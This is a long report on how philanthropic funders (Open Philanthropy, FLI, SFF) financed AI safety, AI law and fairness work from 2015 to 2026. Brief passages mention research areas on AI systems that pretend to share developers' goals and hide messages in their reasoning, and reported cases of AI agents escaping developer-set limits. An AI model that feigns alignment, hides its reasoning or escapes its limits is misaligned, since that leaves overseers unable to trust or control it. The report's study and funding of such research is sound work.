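The leading legal example in 2015 was a self-driving car crash, but the legal grants of the next decade mostly concerned harm on a scale that courts rarely handle. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — General Support* describes the project's aim as reducing existential risks from AI and biological threats. Open Philanthropy also funded the project's summer fellowship on law and the risks of advanced AI, and Good Ventures funded the Vista Institute to develop AI law and policy as an academic field.

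The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to guard against harm at this scale. Suppose its system has one chance in 10,000 of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no company could pay $10 trillion, and after such a catastrophe there might be no working court to order payment. Weil, the Touro law professor whose research Open Philanthropy supported, has proposed that courts make companies pay for such risks earlier, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure could have been catastrophic.

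Weil and Asaro both worked on the law of damages and worried about harm for which nobody would pay. But Asaro feared that heavy liability would keep useful products off the market, while Weil wants liability heavy enough to deter dangerous ones. Much of Asaro's purpose was to compensate victims, whereas Weil sees cases over small harms partly as a way to prevent larger ones.

The Legal Priorities Project later became the Institute for Law & AI. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* describes it as an independent think tank concerned with risks that could affect "the trajectory of human civilization". In 2026 LawAI announced a commentary, written with a Cambridge programme, on the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It contrasted the Act with product liability and data protection law, which covered AI only incidentally. Those older laws were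 the main subject of legal work on AI in 2015. The institute also addressed recent cases in which AI agents escaped the limits their developers had set.

### What the funder's calls included and excluded

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical proposals, *Request for Proposals*, was the most restrictive. It offered about $40 million for 21 research areas, including AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, hidden messages in a model's written reasoning, and ways to read a model's internal workings. Neither fairness nor machine ethics was on the list. Staff expected to fund some work outside the listed areas, but they could ask applicants to connect their projects to one of two concerns: keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control, or finding methods that still work on superintelligence. An applicant like Ziebart, who wanted classifiers to be less confident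 in new conditions, would have found it harder to get funding than in 2015.

The governance call, which the funder had opened under its old name, was wider. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* included law as one of six subject areas and mentioned "relevant legal issues such as liability and antitrust". The sample projects in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* included a paper on frontier AI and tort law, the law of compensation for harm. But the funder was not seeking "AI governance work that doesn’t have likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks". A lawyer could therefore propose to study liability for an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, but would need an unusual argument to propose a study of liability for a wrongly rejected mortgage.

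Coefficient Giving also usually preferred first grants of between $200,000 and $2 million a year, and it thought smaller projects should ideally go to other funders. Each of the four 2015 grants for law and research conduct totaled less than $200,000. Someone planning another project like Asaro's could still apply, but was supposed to try other funders first.

The governance call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving planned to open more such calls eventually, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps and filling them. Later that year it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new organisations, and advertised $2 million to $20 million for new teams and $20 million to more than $200 million for the largest plans. According to *Build something important*, each idea on its list was meant to reduce "the potentially catastrophic risks from AI".

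This plan includes accountability. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. These institutions make companies explain what they have done. An auditor of frontier models would do for a few large developers roughly what Wallach and Marchant wanted review boards to do inside companies generally.

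In June 2026, a different part of the same organisation opened a broader call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists a budget of $10 million to $30 million and describes the aim as ensuring that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The call covered research and policy, but not building new AI tools. Coefficient Giving's *RFP* redirected applicants concerned mainly with extinction-level threats to another fund.

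This clearly shows that the funder supports more than technical alignment and frontier governance, though the top of the budget is only about 3 percent of the $1 billion expected for AI safety, security and field-building. Staff also judge proposals by their expected effect on health and economic prosperity. A project on biased medical software in a poor country could do well by that measure, while one on the right to an explanation might not, because its benefits are harder to express in years of life or income.

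### Separate donors for AI ethics

Other donors had meanwhile begun to fund the subjects that Open Philanthropy left aside. In January 2017, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. "Advancing accountable and fair AI" was one of five issues the fund might address. *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* described the fund as one of several new efforts to watch over AI, and noted that much of the money came from the technology industry.

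The first grants followed in July. Omidyar Network (2017) reported that they totalled $7.6 million for nine organisations, more than FLI had awarded in its 2015 program. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab received $5.9 million for work on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, including the danger that AI reinforces existing biases. The remaining $1.7 million went to seven others. They included AI Now, for research on bias and healthcare, and FAT ML, which organised the early workshops on fairness in machine learning, for a conference. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge received money to bring lawyers and engineers together on making AI decisions understandable before new European data protection rules took effect.

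Another possible explanation for why risk-focused funders did so little on fairness is that they left the subject to donors who were already funding it. FLI had told its applicants in 2015 that it wanted to fund work that conventional sources would not, and Coefficient Giving still considers how neglected a problem is when it assesses a grant. The $27 million from Hoffman, Omidyar and others would give such funders a good reason to spend their money elsewhere. The explanation fits self-driving cars especially well, since they came first on the legal list in the 2015 research priorities document and were one of the new fund's three initial areas two years later.

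The dates fit less well for Open Philanthropy. It chose AI risk as a priority almost two years before the ethics fund existed. Its list of governance grants from 2015 and 2016 contains no project described as fairness research, so the new donors did not take over a subject it had been funding. In 2020 its staff gave a different reason for their focus, the importance of humanity's long-term future, though they also thought few people in AI governance shared it.

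Coefficient Giving expects a large increase in donations to AI safety and is expanding its own grants now so that organisations will be large enough to use the money. If it considered only how neglected a field is, the expected donations would be a reason to slow down.

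## The Future of Life Institute's later grants, 2018 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) designed the 2015 program, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, and has continued to issue calls for proposals. FLI's later grants are therefore the fairest comparison with 2015, although its money came from a different donor after 2021 and its annual spending had reached $17 million by 2024.

### The 2018 round

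FLI opened its second call on 20 December 2017 and limited it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at every cognitive task, or learn to. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) required applicants to address AGI directly or "clearly explain how the proposed work is a necessary stepping stone" towards safe and beneficial AGI. In 2015 FLI had only given priority to such work, and a probable first step was enough. Peter Asaro might have been able to argue that liability for shopping programs was a necessary step, but Heather Roff, who proposed a database of weapons that armies already had, would have found it much harder to make that case for her project.

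FLI explained the restriction by pointing to other funders. It wrote that the field had grown since 2015, but that many of the newcomers focused on immediate or fairly short-term issues and few resources went to problems that would matter once AGI existed. FLI did not mention the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which had started eleven months earlier. Because FLI's stated reason appears in the call itself, it is better evidence than an explanation offered years later.

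FLI expected about 70 percent of the money to go to computer science and closely related fields, up from 50 percent in 2015. The other 30 percent was for economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach. FLI offered no centre grants this time.

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that 181 teams applied and asked for $47 million. Ten won, about one in 18, compared with one in eight in 2015. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the awards. The descriptions of their subjects below are based on the abstracts in the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*.

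| Recipient | Subject, in brief | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Institutions for governing advanced AI | Policy and forecasting | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter | Mathematical theory of controlling a superintelligent agent | Technical safety | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Learning the preferences of different kinds of people | Technical safety | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Breaking hard reasoning into small tasks, to keep AI under oversight | Technical safety | $225,000 |
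| The Anh Han | Incentives to keep a safety agreement during an AI race | Policy and forecasting | $224,747 |
| Jose Hernandez-Orallo | Measuring how general an AI system is, and the risks that follow | Technical safety | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone | Teaching robots morality through feedback from human teammates | Machine ethics | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | How people coordinate with unfamiliar partners | Technical safety | $150,000 |
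| Stefano Ermon | Inferring goals from the behaviour of interacting people | Technical safety | $100,000 |
| James Miller | A guide to economists' utility functions for AGI theorists | Technical safety | $78,289 |
| Total | | | $2,000,036 |

Three of the ten projects concern ethics or governance, and none concerns law. Those three received $700,747, or 35 percent of the money. This was slightly more than FLI had set aside for all the non-technical fields.

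Dafoe's grant supported the Oxford group that became GovAI. He planned to study Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify international agreements, and the properties of AI systems that might affect how states govern them. Han, at Teesside University, proposed to model AI developers as players in a game who can follow safety procedures or skip them to get ahead. He wanted to compare rewards with punishments, whether from other developers or from an institution, and find out which would get developers to follow the procedures without slowing progress more than necessary.

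Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wanted to put robots on teams with people. Human teammates would give a robot negative feedback when it did something they considered immoral, until it developed what he called an "inner-conscience". Seth Baum's objection to learning ethics from a survey applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because the robot would learn from whoever happened to be on its team.

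A project's title or a researcher's field can be misleading. The abstract for Tenenbaum's "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation" is about coordination and avoiding accidents, not discrimination. Miller is an economist, but he wrote about superintelligence, not jobs or markets. Ermon's project had a purely technical title, but the grant may have helped pay for his group's December 2018 fairness paper.

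By share of the money, the two rounds compare as follows.

| Subject category | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 50.1% | 65.0% |
| Policy and forecasting | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| Machine ethics | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Law, research conduct, economics and education | 13.5% | 0% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% |

Machine ethics and policy kept almost exactly their old shares. Law, research conduct, economics and education disappeared, and technical safety gained what they lost.

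The 2018 round had only ten grants, so some of this could be chance. Two of the 37 grants in 2015 were for law and accountability. If each 2018 grant had the same odds of going to that category, the probability of none doing so would be (35/37)<sup>10</sup>, or 57 percent, so the lack of a legal grant proves nothing by itself. Eight of the 37 were in the four categories that disappeared, and the probability of losing all four by chance is (29/37)<sup>10</sup>, or about 9 percent. The wording of the call is stronger evidence than the awards. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, also told Conn that the round was "more narrowly focused on research in AGI safety and strategy".

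### What became of Musk's $10 million

Both rounds used money from the $10 million that Elon Musk pledged in 2015. If all of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 went into the first 37 grants, Musk's gift covered the other $5.5 million, and the two rounds together used $7.5 million of it. If the first round instead used the full $6 million that FLI had planned to take from his gift, the total is $8 million.

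That leaves $2 million to $2.5 million that no published round of grants accounts for. FLI may have spent it on administration, conferences or larger renewals of the first grants, or Musk may not have paid the whole pledge. FLI's 2018 accounts show that some of that year's $3 million in spending still supported first-round projects, but they do not give a balance for the gift. The next entry in FLI's *Archives* of grant programs dates from April 2021, shortly before FLI became much richer.

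### Buterin's gift and the fellowships

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) what its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls a "major unconditional contribution." Part of it serves as an endowment. In 2024 FLI took in about $85,000 but spent $17.4 million. Of that, $8.4 million went to grantmaking, more than FLI awarded in the whole 2015 program. Since the 2021 contribution, FLI has not needed to please a donor, so it has chosen its subjects for itself.

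The institute's first choice was narrow, a $25 million, multi-year program of grants for "AI existential safety". Max Tegmark and two of the institute's grants staff announced it on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The program centered on two fellowships named after Buterin, one for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers.

Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes five years of funding for doctoral fellows. At American, British and Canadian universities, this covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses. At the maximum stipend, the total is $250,000 excluding tuition and fees, and only four of the 37 grants in 2015 were larger.

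In this field, AI existential safety means research on how AI might cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and on how to prevent that. FLI now lists both Buterin fellowships as "technical", so an applicant's research must be technical and concern a danger of that size.

Ten of the 2015 grants would probably count as technical research on existential risk without much dispute: those to Russell, Fallenstein, Evans, Steunebrink, Herd, Christiano, Weller, Kumar, Selman and Sotala. They studied how to give AI systems suitable goals, how to control systems that change themselves, or what superhuman AI could do. Together they received $1,296,689, or 19 percent of the money. The grant to Bostrom's centre and the three other policy and forecasting grants also addressed existential risk, but were mostly not technical. Including them raises the share to 46 percent.

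Other computer scientists would have had to argue that their projects qualified. Brian Ziebart could have argued that an overconfident classifier is a small version of an overconfident superintelligence, and Daniel Weld that a robot that breaks vases is a small version of one that does far worse. But Conitzer, Rossi, Roff, Webb and Vardi would almost certainly have failed. Asaro, Wallach and Wooldridge would almost certainly have failed too, because they used the methods of law and ethics, even though all three of their projects addressed advanced AI.

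This test is stricter than the one in 2018, which Dafoe and Han passed with work on governance. It is a weaker guide to what the fellows eventually write, because a student with five years of secure funding can take up new subjects, as several of the 2015 grantees did when they turned to fairness.

The Future of Life Institute named only two doctoral and two postdoctoral fellows in 2024, its third class. It also created a doctoral fellowship on AI governance in the United States and China, which extended the program to non-technical work, though still about advanced AI. According to the institute's *Fellowships*, it is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the program, and it has not set a date for resuming.

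### Grants on poverty, world institutions and concentrated power

FLI had meanwhile begun to fund other subjects. Its archive lists a nuclear war research program in September 2022 and general grants for 2021, 2022 and 2023. Its calls for AI proposals changed in 2024.

In February 2024 FLI opened two small grant calls, one on how AI might affect the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, energy and climate, and one for designs of global institutions to govern AGI. In *Realising Aspirational Futures* (2024), FLI told applicants to the second call to explain how their institution would reduce the risks of advanced AI and spread its benefits as widely as possible.

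The two calls drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 winners, who received $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total. Ten of the winning projects were about the development goals. Nicholas Ngepah in South Africa and Patrick Owoche in Kenya studied maternal mortality, Andrés García-Suaza in Colombia studied jobs and poverty, and the others covered health, heat, climate and poverty in Nigeria, Ethiopia, India, Serbia, Slovenia and low-income settings generally. The other six were designs for institutions, including a "CERN for AI" by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, modelled on the European physics laboratory, and a treaty against misaligned AGI by José Villalobos Ruiz of the Institute for Law & AI. Katharina Zuegel's "Fair Trade AI" was a mechanism for making AGI trustworthy and beneficial, so it is another project that a keyword search could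 miscount as a fairness grant.

The development grants deal with poor people's lives in the near future, which nothing in the 2018 round did. However, $15,000 pays for a paper but hardly for a research program. FLI also had its own argument to support, which was that the world could have the benefits of AI without AGI. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures program, said that systems built for specific problems could already deliver much of what AI companies promise from more powerful ones. A good paper on maternal mortality would help to support that argument.

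The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a much larger call in 2024, offering up to $4 million for projects against the concentration of power. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes the dangers as government surveillance, corporate monopoly, and automated decisions that take away people's control over their own lives. The listed topics included "legal remedies" for abuses of power, redistribution of income, and AI under public control. Applicants could therefore work on present problems, but FLI would probably reject anyone who dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or the need for advanced AI to be safe.

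It awarded grants to 13 projects, several of which are closer to Asaro's subject than anything in the 2018 round. The Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI, is working out when American agencies should let national security influence antitrust cases against AI companies. Another project reviews the law on mass surveillance by AI. Journalists at CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is investigating the companies' influence on politics and the military.

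The largest award, $1,661,750, went to OpenMined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation*. FLI had expected grants of $100,000 to $500,000. OpenMined is building a system that lets news organisations and other data owners keep their data on their own computers, answer AI companies' queries there, and get paid for each query. Courts are already hearing the dispute over who should pay for training data. OpenMined's system would create a market with technical controls on access to the data, so that owners would not have to sue.

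FLI also makes grants directly to institutions. For 2024 the Future of Life Institute highlights six:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | General support | $1,850,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI and global risks, such as nuclear war | $1,500,000 |
| The Elders | Campaign for long-term thinking by world leaders | $294,160 |
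| Encode | Young people's campaigning on AI | $250,000 |
| Tarbell | Reporting on "current & future harms from AI" | $150,000 |
| University of Virginia | Anton Korinek's work on the economics of transformative AI | $109,564 |

The Tarbell grant is the clearest example of FLI funding work on present harm, though it also covers future harm and is one of the smallest grants.

### Unions, parents and churches

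In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered up to $5 million to educate and organise the public. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* argues that politicians underestimate how worried people are, and that campaigns among unions, religious groups and others would correct this. FLI strongly preferred applicants who employed professional organisers.

Seven of the 14 projects deal at least partly with AI's present effects. Two work with trade unions, including unions in Germany and Greece, and another trains students and workers in fields that AI has disrupted. The others concern children's use of AI, creative jobs, the power of large technology companies in California, and an "AI Corporate Accountability Hub". Four of the 14 are about superintelligence, superhuman AI or military risk, including a campaign for an international moratorium on scaling up AI. The rest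 organise Buddhists, other religious communities and young people.

The following winter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a separate call for religious projects. Technion's *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race* (2026) lists a deadline of 2 February 2026 and expected requests of $100,000 to $150,000. According to FLI's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, the winners come from several continents and include Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews. FLI's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records an earlier grant of $174,000 for Latter-day Saints to discuss the ethics of AI.

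That grant is one of eight institutional grants in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*. The others include a second grant for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, as well as grants for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, a journalistic investigation of technology companies' ties with governments, and fellowships for careers in European AI policy.

FLI's later grants returned to moral questions. In 2025 it paid people with moral authority in their communities to speak about AI. This was not research on machine ethics, unlike Conitzer's 2015 project, which aimed to find out what people thought was right and build it into software, though neither approach is obviously better.

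### Counting the grants

FLI has not given amounts for most of the awards from 2025, so the comparison over the whole period has to use the number of grants.

| Subject category | 2015 | 2018 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy and forecasting | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| Machine ethics | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Law and accountability | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Research conduct | 2 | 0 | 0 |
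| Economics | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Education | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 10 | 53 |

The last column covers the 16 small awards, nine of the 13 on concentrated power, the 14 on public engagement and the 14 institutional grants. It leaves out the fellowships, which received much of FLI's technical money. Adding the four fellows of 2024 would raise technical safety to 6 of 57. The column also leaves out the religious projects, most of which would probably count as education, the category that includes outreach.

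FLI narrowed its program in 2018 and widened it again from 2024, but with a different mix of grants than in 2015. Eight in ten of the grants in the last column are for policy or education, compared with about one in six in 2015, and none are for machine ethics or research conduct. Most of the 2015 grantees were scholars researching a question, while many of the recent ones are campaigners or journalists who already have a view of the danger and want to publicize it.

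FLI returned to funding law with four grants, for antitrust, surveillance, the accountability hub and the treaty design. The treaty design received $15,000, and the other three grants came from calls with expected awards of $100,000 to $500,000 each. Together the four are probably worth between $315,000 and $1.5 million, more than the $253,892 that went to law in 2015. If FLI spent as much on grantmaking in 2025 as in 2024, law's share over the two years was between 2 and 9 percent. It was 3.8 percent in 2015, so law's share may not have fallen.

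Four journalism grants in the last column could also count as accountability, which would raise the total for law from four to eight. They are listed under education because reporters, though they can embarrass a company, cannot force it to explain itself or pay.

A list of FLI's grants also leaves out the legal work it does itself. In 2015 it paid Roff to bring evidence about autonomous weapons to diplomats. By 2018 its own staff were speaking at the UN talks, and it had collected more than 3,000 signatures for a pledge not to build such weapons. In 2024 its staff took part in conferences in Freetown and Vienna on a weapons treaty and wrote a guide for diplomats. FLI also campaigned that year to make everyone in the "supply chain" of a deepfake liable for it, which is a narrower and much firmer answer to Asaro's problem than he ever gave. It spent $5.3 million on policy work in 2024. It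 had hired people to work on weapons law, although someone who looked only at its grants would conclude that it had lost interest in the subject.

However, none of the 100 grants in the table is for fairness research, meaning research on discrimination by automated decisions. In its account of 2024, the Future of Life Institute does mention biased training data, but as a danger of autonomous weapons, one that West African delegates discussed in Freetown.

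## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is devoted to existential risk, set aside money explicitly for fairness, which neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy had done. SFF mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who paid for the San Juan conference. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for the fund three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that Tallinn created it largely to avoid making donation decisions himself, so that people would have less reason to treat every conversation with him as a chance to raise money. The fund relies on recommenders, who evaluate applications and propose amounts.

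The Survival and Flourishing Fund added money for fairness in 2024, when its total funding fell. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $2 million for the first round in late 2019 and about $42 million for the two rounds of 2023, including $9.6 million from a partner program. The 2024 total was about $24 million, of which $4.1 million went to a separate round for computer hardware that could help enforce limits on AI. That was nearly twice what the fairness recommenders directed that year.

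### What the fund meant by fairness, and why it got a track

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), a society is fair when "morally arbitrary facts don’t avoidably determine people’s life chances". The fund gives no examples of such facts, but race, birthplace and parents' income are presumably among them. The word "avoidably" excludes bad luck that nobody could have prevented.

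The fund's definition sets a standard for a whole society, while fairness research mostly examines the decisions of particular programs. A bank that predicted perfectly who would repay would pass the equalized-odds test even if it approved one group half as often as another. There could still be an injustice by the fund's definition if people in the group with fewer approvals were poorer because of where they were born. Better lending software would not remove that injustice.

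The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) lists four aims for the Fairness Track: to give the "global majority" (roughly, the people of poorer and non-Western countries) more influence over AI and more of its benefits; to resist monopolies in advanced AI; to prevent conflicts and abuses of power based on unfair discrimination; and to include more kinds of people in governing and using AI. Only the aim about discrimination is close to fairness research. A study of biased lending software would fit that aim, but an antitrust project or a fellowship for African policy researchers would fit the track equally well.

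The fund opened a Freedom Track at the same time. It described a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and it invited work on free speech, privacy, private property and the sovereignty of self-governing territories. The fund was concerned about concentrated power in both tracks.

The fund created separate tracks because a group seeking bipartisan agreement will tend to leave out values championed mainly by the left or mainly by the right, even if everyone would benefit from them. Its staff thought fairness and freedom were such values and seemed partisan only within today's politics. Separate tracks would let strong supporters of each value apply to reviewers who shared it.

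This argument applies less to the fund than to an ordinary committee, because the fund had never required consensus. It was designed to favour applicants who excited at least one recommender. But that doesn't help someone who studies discrimination if none of the recommenders cares much about the subject. The main effect of the tracks was probably to change who the recommenders were.

The fund also gave a reason connected to its original purpose. It called making advanced AI serve fairness and freedom a moral imperative "in its own right" and an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks. FLI had used almost the same metaphor in its 2018 call but had left each applicant to make the case. SFF made the case itself, so fairness researchers could apply without having to write about extinction.

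### How the fund turns opinions into grants

The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, a recommender gives the software a curve showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall, until more money would do no good. Recommenders do not vote or name grant sizes. Tallinn draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct the first dollar and each later one.

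The software then hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender whom Tallinn most wants to direct the next dollars and gives the money to the applicant that recommender most wants to fund, given what the applicant has already received.

Suppose a funder gives out $500,000 in steps of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ruth and Sam, assess three applicants: a safety laboratory, a think tank and a fairness laboratory. The numbers show how much each recommender values giving each applicant the next $100,000.

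| Who is judging what | 1st step | 2nd step | 3rd step | 4th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder, on money directed by Ruth | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Funder, on money directed by Sam | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ruth, on the safety laboratory | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ruth, on the think tank | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ruth, on the fairness laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam, on the safety laboratory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sam, on the think tank | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
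| Sam, on the fairness laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Ruth directs the first two steps because the funder values them at 10 and 8, and Sam's first at 7. She gives $100,000 to the safety laboratory. Her value for giving it more then drops to 7, so she gives the next $100,000 to the think tank. Sam directs the third step and gives the money to the fairness laboratory. Ruth directs the fourth, which the funder values at 6 for her and 5 for Sam, and gives it to the safety laboratory. Sam directs the last, which the funder values at 5 for him and 4 for Ruth, and gives it to the fairness laboratory. The two laboratories end up with $200,000 each and the think tank with $100,000.

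If the software had averaged Ruth's and Sam's numbers instead, the think tank would have received $200,000 and the fairness laboratory only $100,000. If it had funded only what both of them valued at 3 or more, the fairness laboratory would have received nothing.

If Sam doubled all his numbers, his favourite would get no more money, because the software compares his numbers only with one another. The funder decides how much influence he has. If the funder halved the numbers for Sam, he would direct one step instead of two, and the fairness laboratory would lose $100,000 even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

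The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The software adds a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of everyone's. The software can also rerun a finished round with a bigger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used such a rerun to show other donors where another $5 million would have gone.

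In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the Main Track in 2026 complained that colleagues often entered curves that did not reflect their own views. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, that recommender raised the limit for some applicants. Another participant in the round, who might have been the same recommender, thought the limit had made more sense in context but agreed with the complaint overall.

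### The first Fairness grants

Twelve recommenders took part in each of the first two rounds with tracks, six in the Main Track and three in each of the other two. All of them could fund any eligible applicant. The table shows the amounts they directed, in millions of dollars, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

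| Recommenders | Planned, 2024 | Directed, 2024 | Share | Planned, 2025 | Directed, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 3–10 | 11.78 | 62.0% | 6–12 | 14.97 | 43.6% |
| Freedom | 1–3 | 3.29 | 17.3% | 2–4 | 13.99 | 40.8% |
| Fairness | 1–3 | 2.26 | 11.9% | 2–4 | 1.80 | 5.2% |
| Synthetic mean | – | 1.69 | 8.9% | – | 3.58 | 10.4% |
| Total | 5–15 | 19.01 | | 10–20 | 34.33 | |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

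Of the three Fairness recommenders in 2024, only Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face, agreed to be named. The three divided their $2.26 million among 14 recipients and gave eight of them more than $100,000 each.

| Recipient in 2024 | Field | From Fairness recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | AI tools for collective decisions | $419,000 | $538,000 |
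| Emma Pierson, Berkeley | Inequality and health care | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | AI governance | $326,000 | $326,000 |
| Basis Research Institute | General AI research | $296,000 | $296,000 |
| JUSTICE | Law reform in Britain | $258,000 | $258,000 |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | Long-run effects and governance of AI | $233,000 | $280,000 |
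| Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab, Rhode Island | Fair machine learning | $163,000 | $163,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | China and technology policy | $109,000 | $219,000 |

Pierson and the Rhode Island laboratory do fairness research in the narrow sense, which FLI funded only indirectly in 2015. Their $528,000 is 2.8 percent of the round. Including the Brown laboratory would raise the share to 4.5 percent. All of these grants were for general support, so they show whom the fund trusted but not which projects it paid for.

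There is good evidence that most of this money depended on having Fairness recommenders. From 2024, applicants normally had to win a Speculation Grant before the recommenders would consider them. Speculation Grants are quick advance payments approved by trusted individuals called Speculators. None of the Speculators specialised in fairness, though the fund asked them to keep the new tracks' aims in mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of 80 recipients for 2024 shows no Speculation Grant for nine of them, and Fairness recommenders supported eight of those nine. The eight, which include Pierson, the Brown and Rhode Island laboratories and JUSTICE, account for $1.87 million, or 83 percent of the Fairness money.

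Recommenders could invite applications and evaluate applicants who had no Speculation Grant. The Fairness recommenders therefore probably sought out many of their grantees themselves, or chose them after the Speculators had passed them over. In either case, most of these grants would not have come through the fund's usual process.

The simulated average recommender and the recommenders of the other two tracks gave nothing to Pierson, Brown or JUSTICE. This is only weak evidence for the fund's claim that some values lose out under consensus, because the average recommender had just $1.69 million to direct and Fairness recommenders had already given these applicants money, which lowers the value of giving them more.

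Nobody seems to have objected strongly to the Fairness grants. Recommenders may publicly disown a grant they dislike, and in 2024 at least two did so for the Charter Cities Institute, whose money came entirely from the Freedom recommenders. No recommender publicly disowned a grant from the Fairness recommenders in 2024 or 2025.

### A larger round with less money from Fairness recommenders

The fund's recommendations grew by 81 percent in 2025, but the amount directed by Fairness recommenders fell by a fifth, to less than the fund's planned minimum of $2 million. Solaiman returned as a recommender, joined by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the AI researcher Bálint Gyevnár. They supported 21 recipients, more than in 2024, but with smaller amounts.

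| Recipient in 2025 | Field | From Fairness recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | AI governance | $318,000 | $756,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Democratic ways to govern AI | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | Fairness in machine learning | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| FAR AI | Technical safety | $170,000 | $919,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Technical AI governance | $154,000 | $311,000 |
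| BERI-CLTC Collaboration | Support for a Berkeley cybersecurity centre | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | Technical standards for AI | $131,000 | $328,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Aligning AI with human values | $116,000 | $149,000 |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | Security of AI and access to it | $111,000 | $325,000 |

GovAI, FAR AI and the Oxford Martin initiative, all established in AI safety or governance, received 36 percent of the Fairness recommenders' money. Recipients that nobody else supported received 28 percent, down from 64 percent in 2024. A Fairness recommender could reasonably fund GovAI, which supports some research on inequality, but a group like GovAI would probably have received the money without a Fairness Track.

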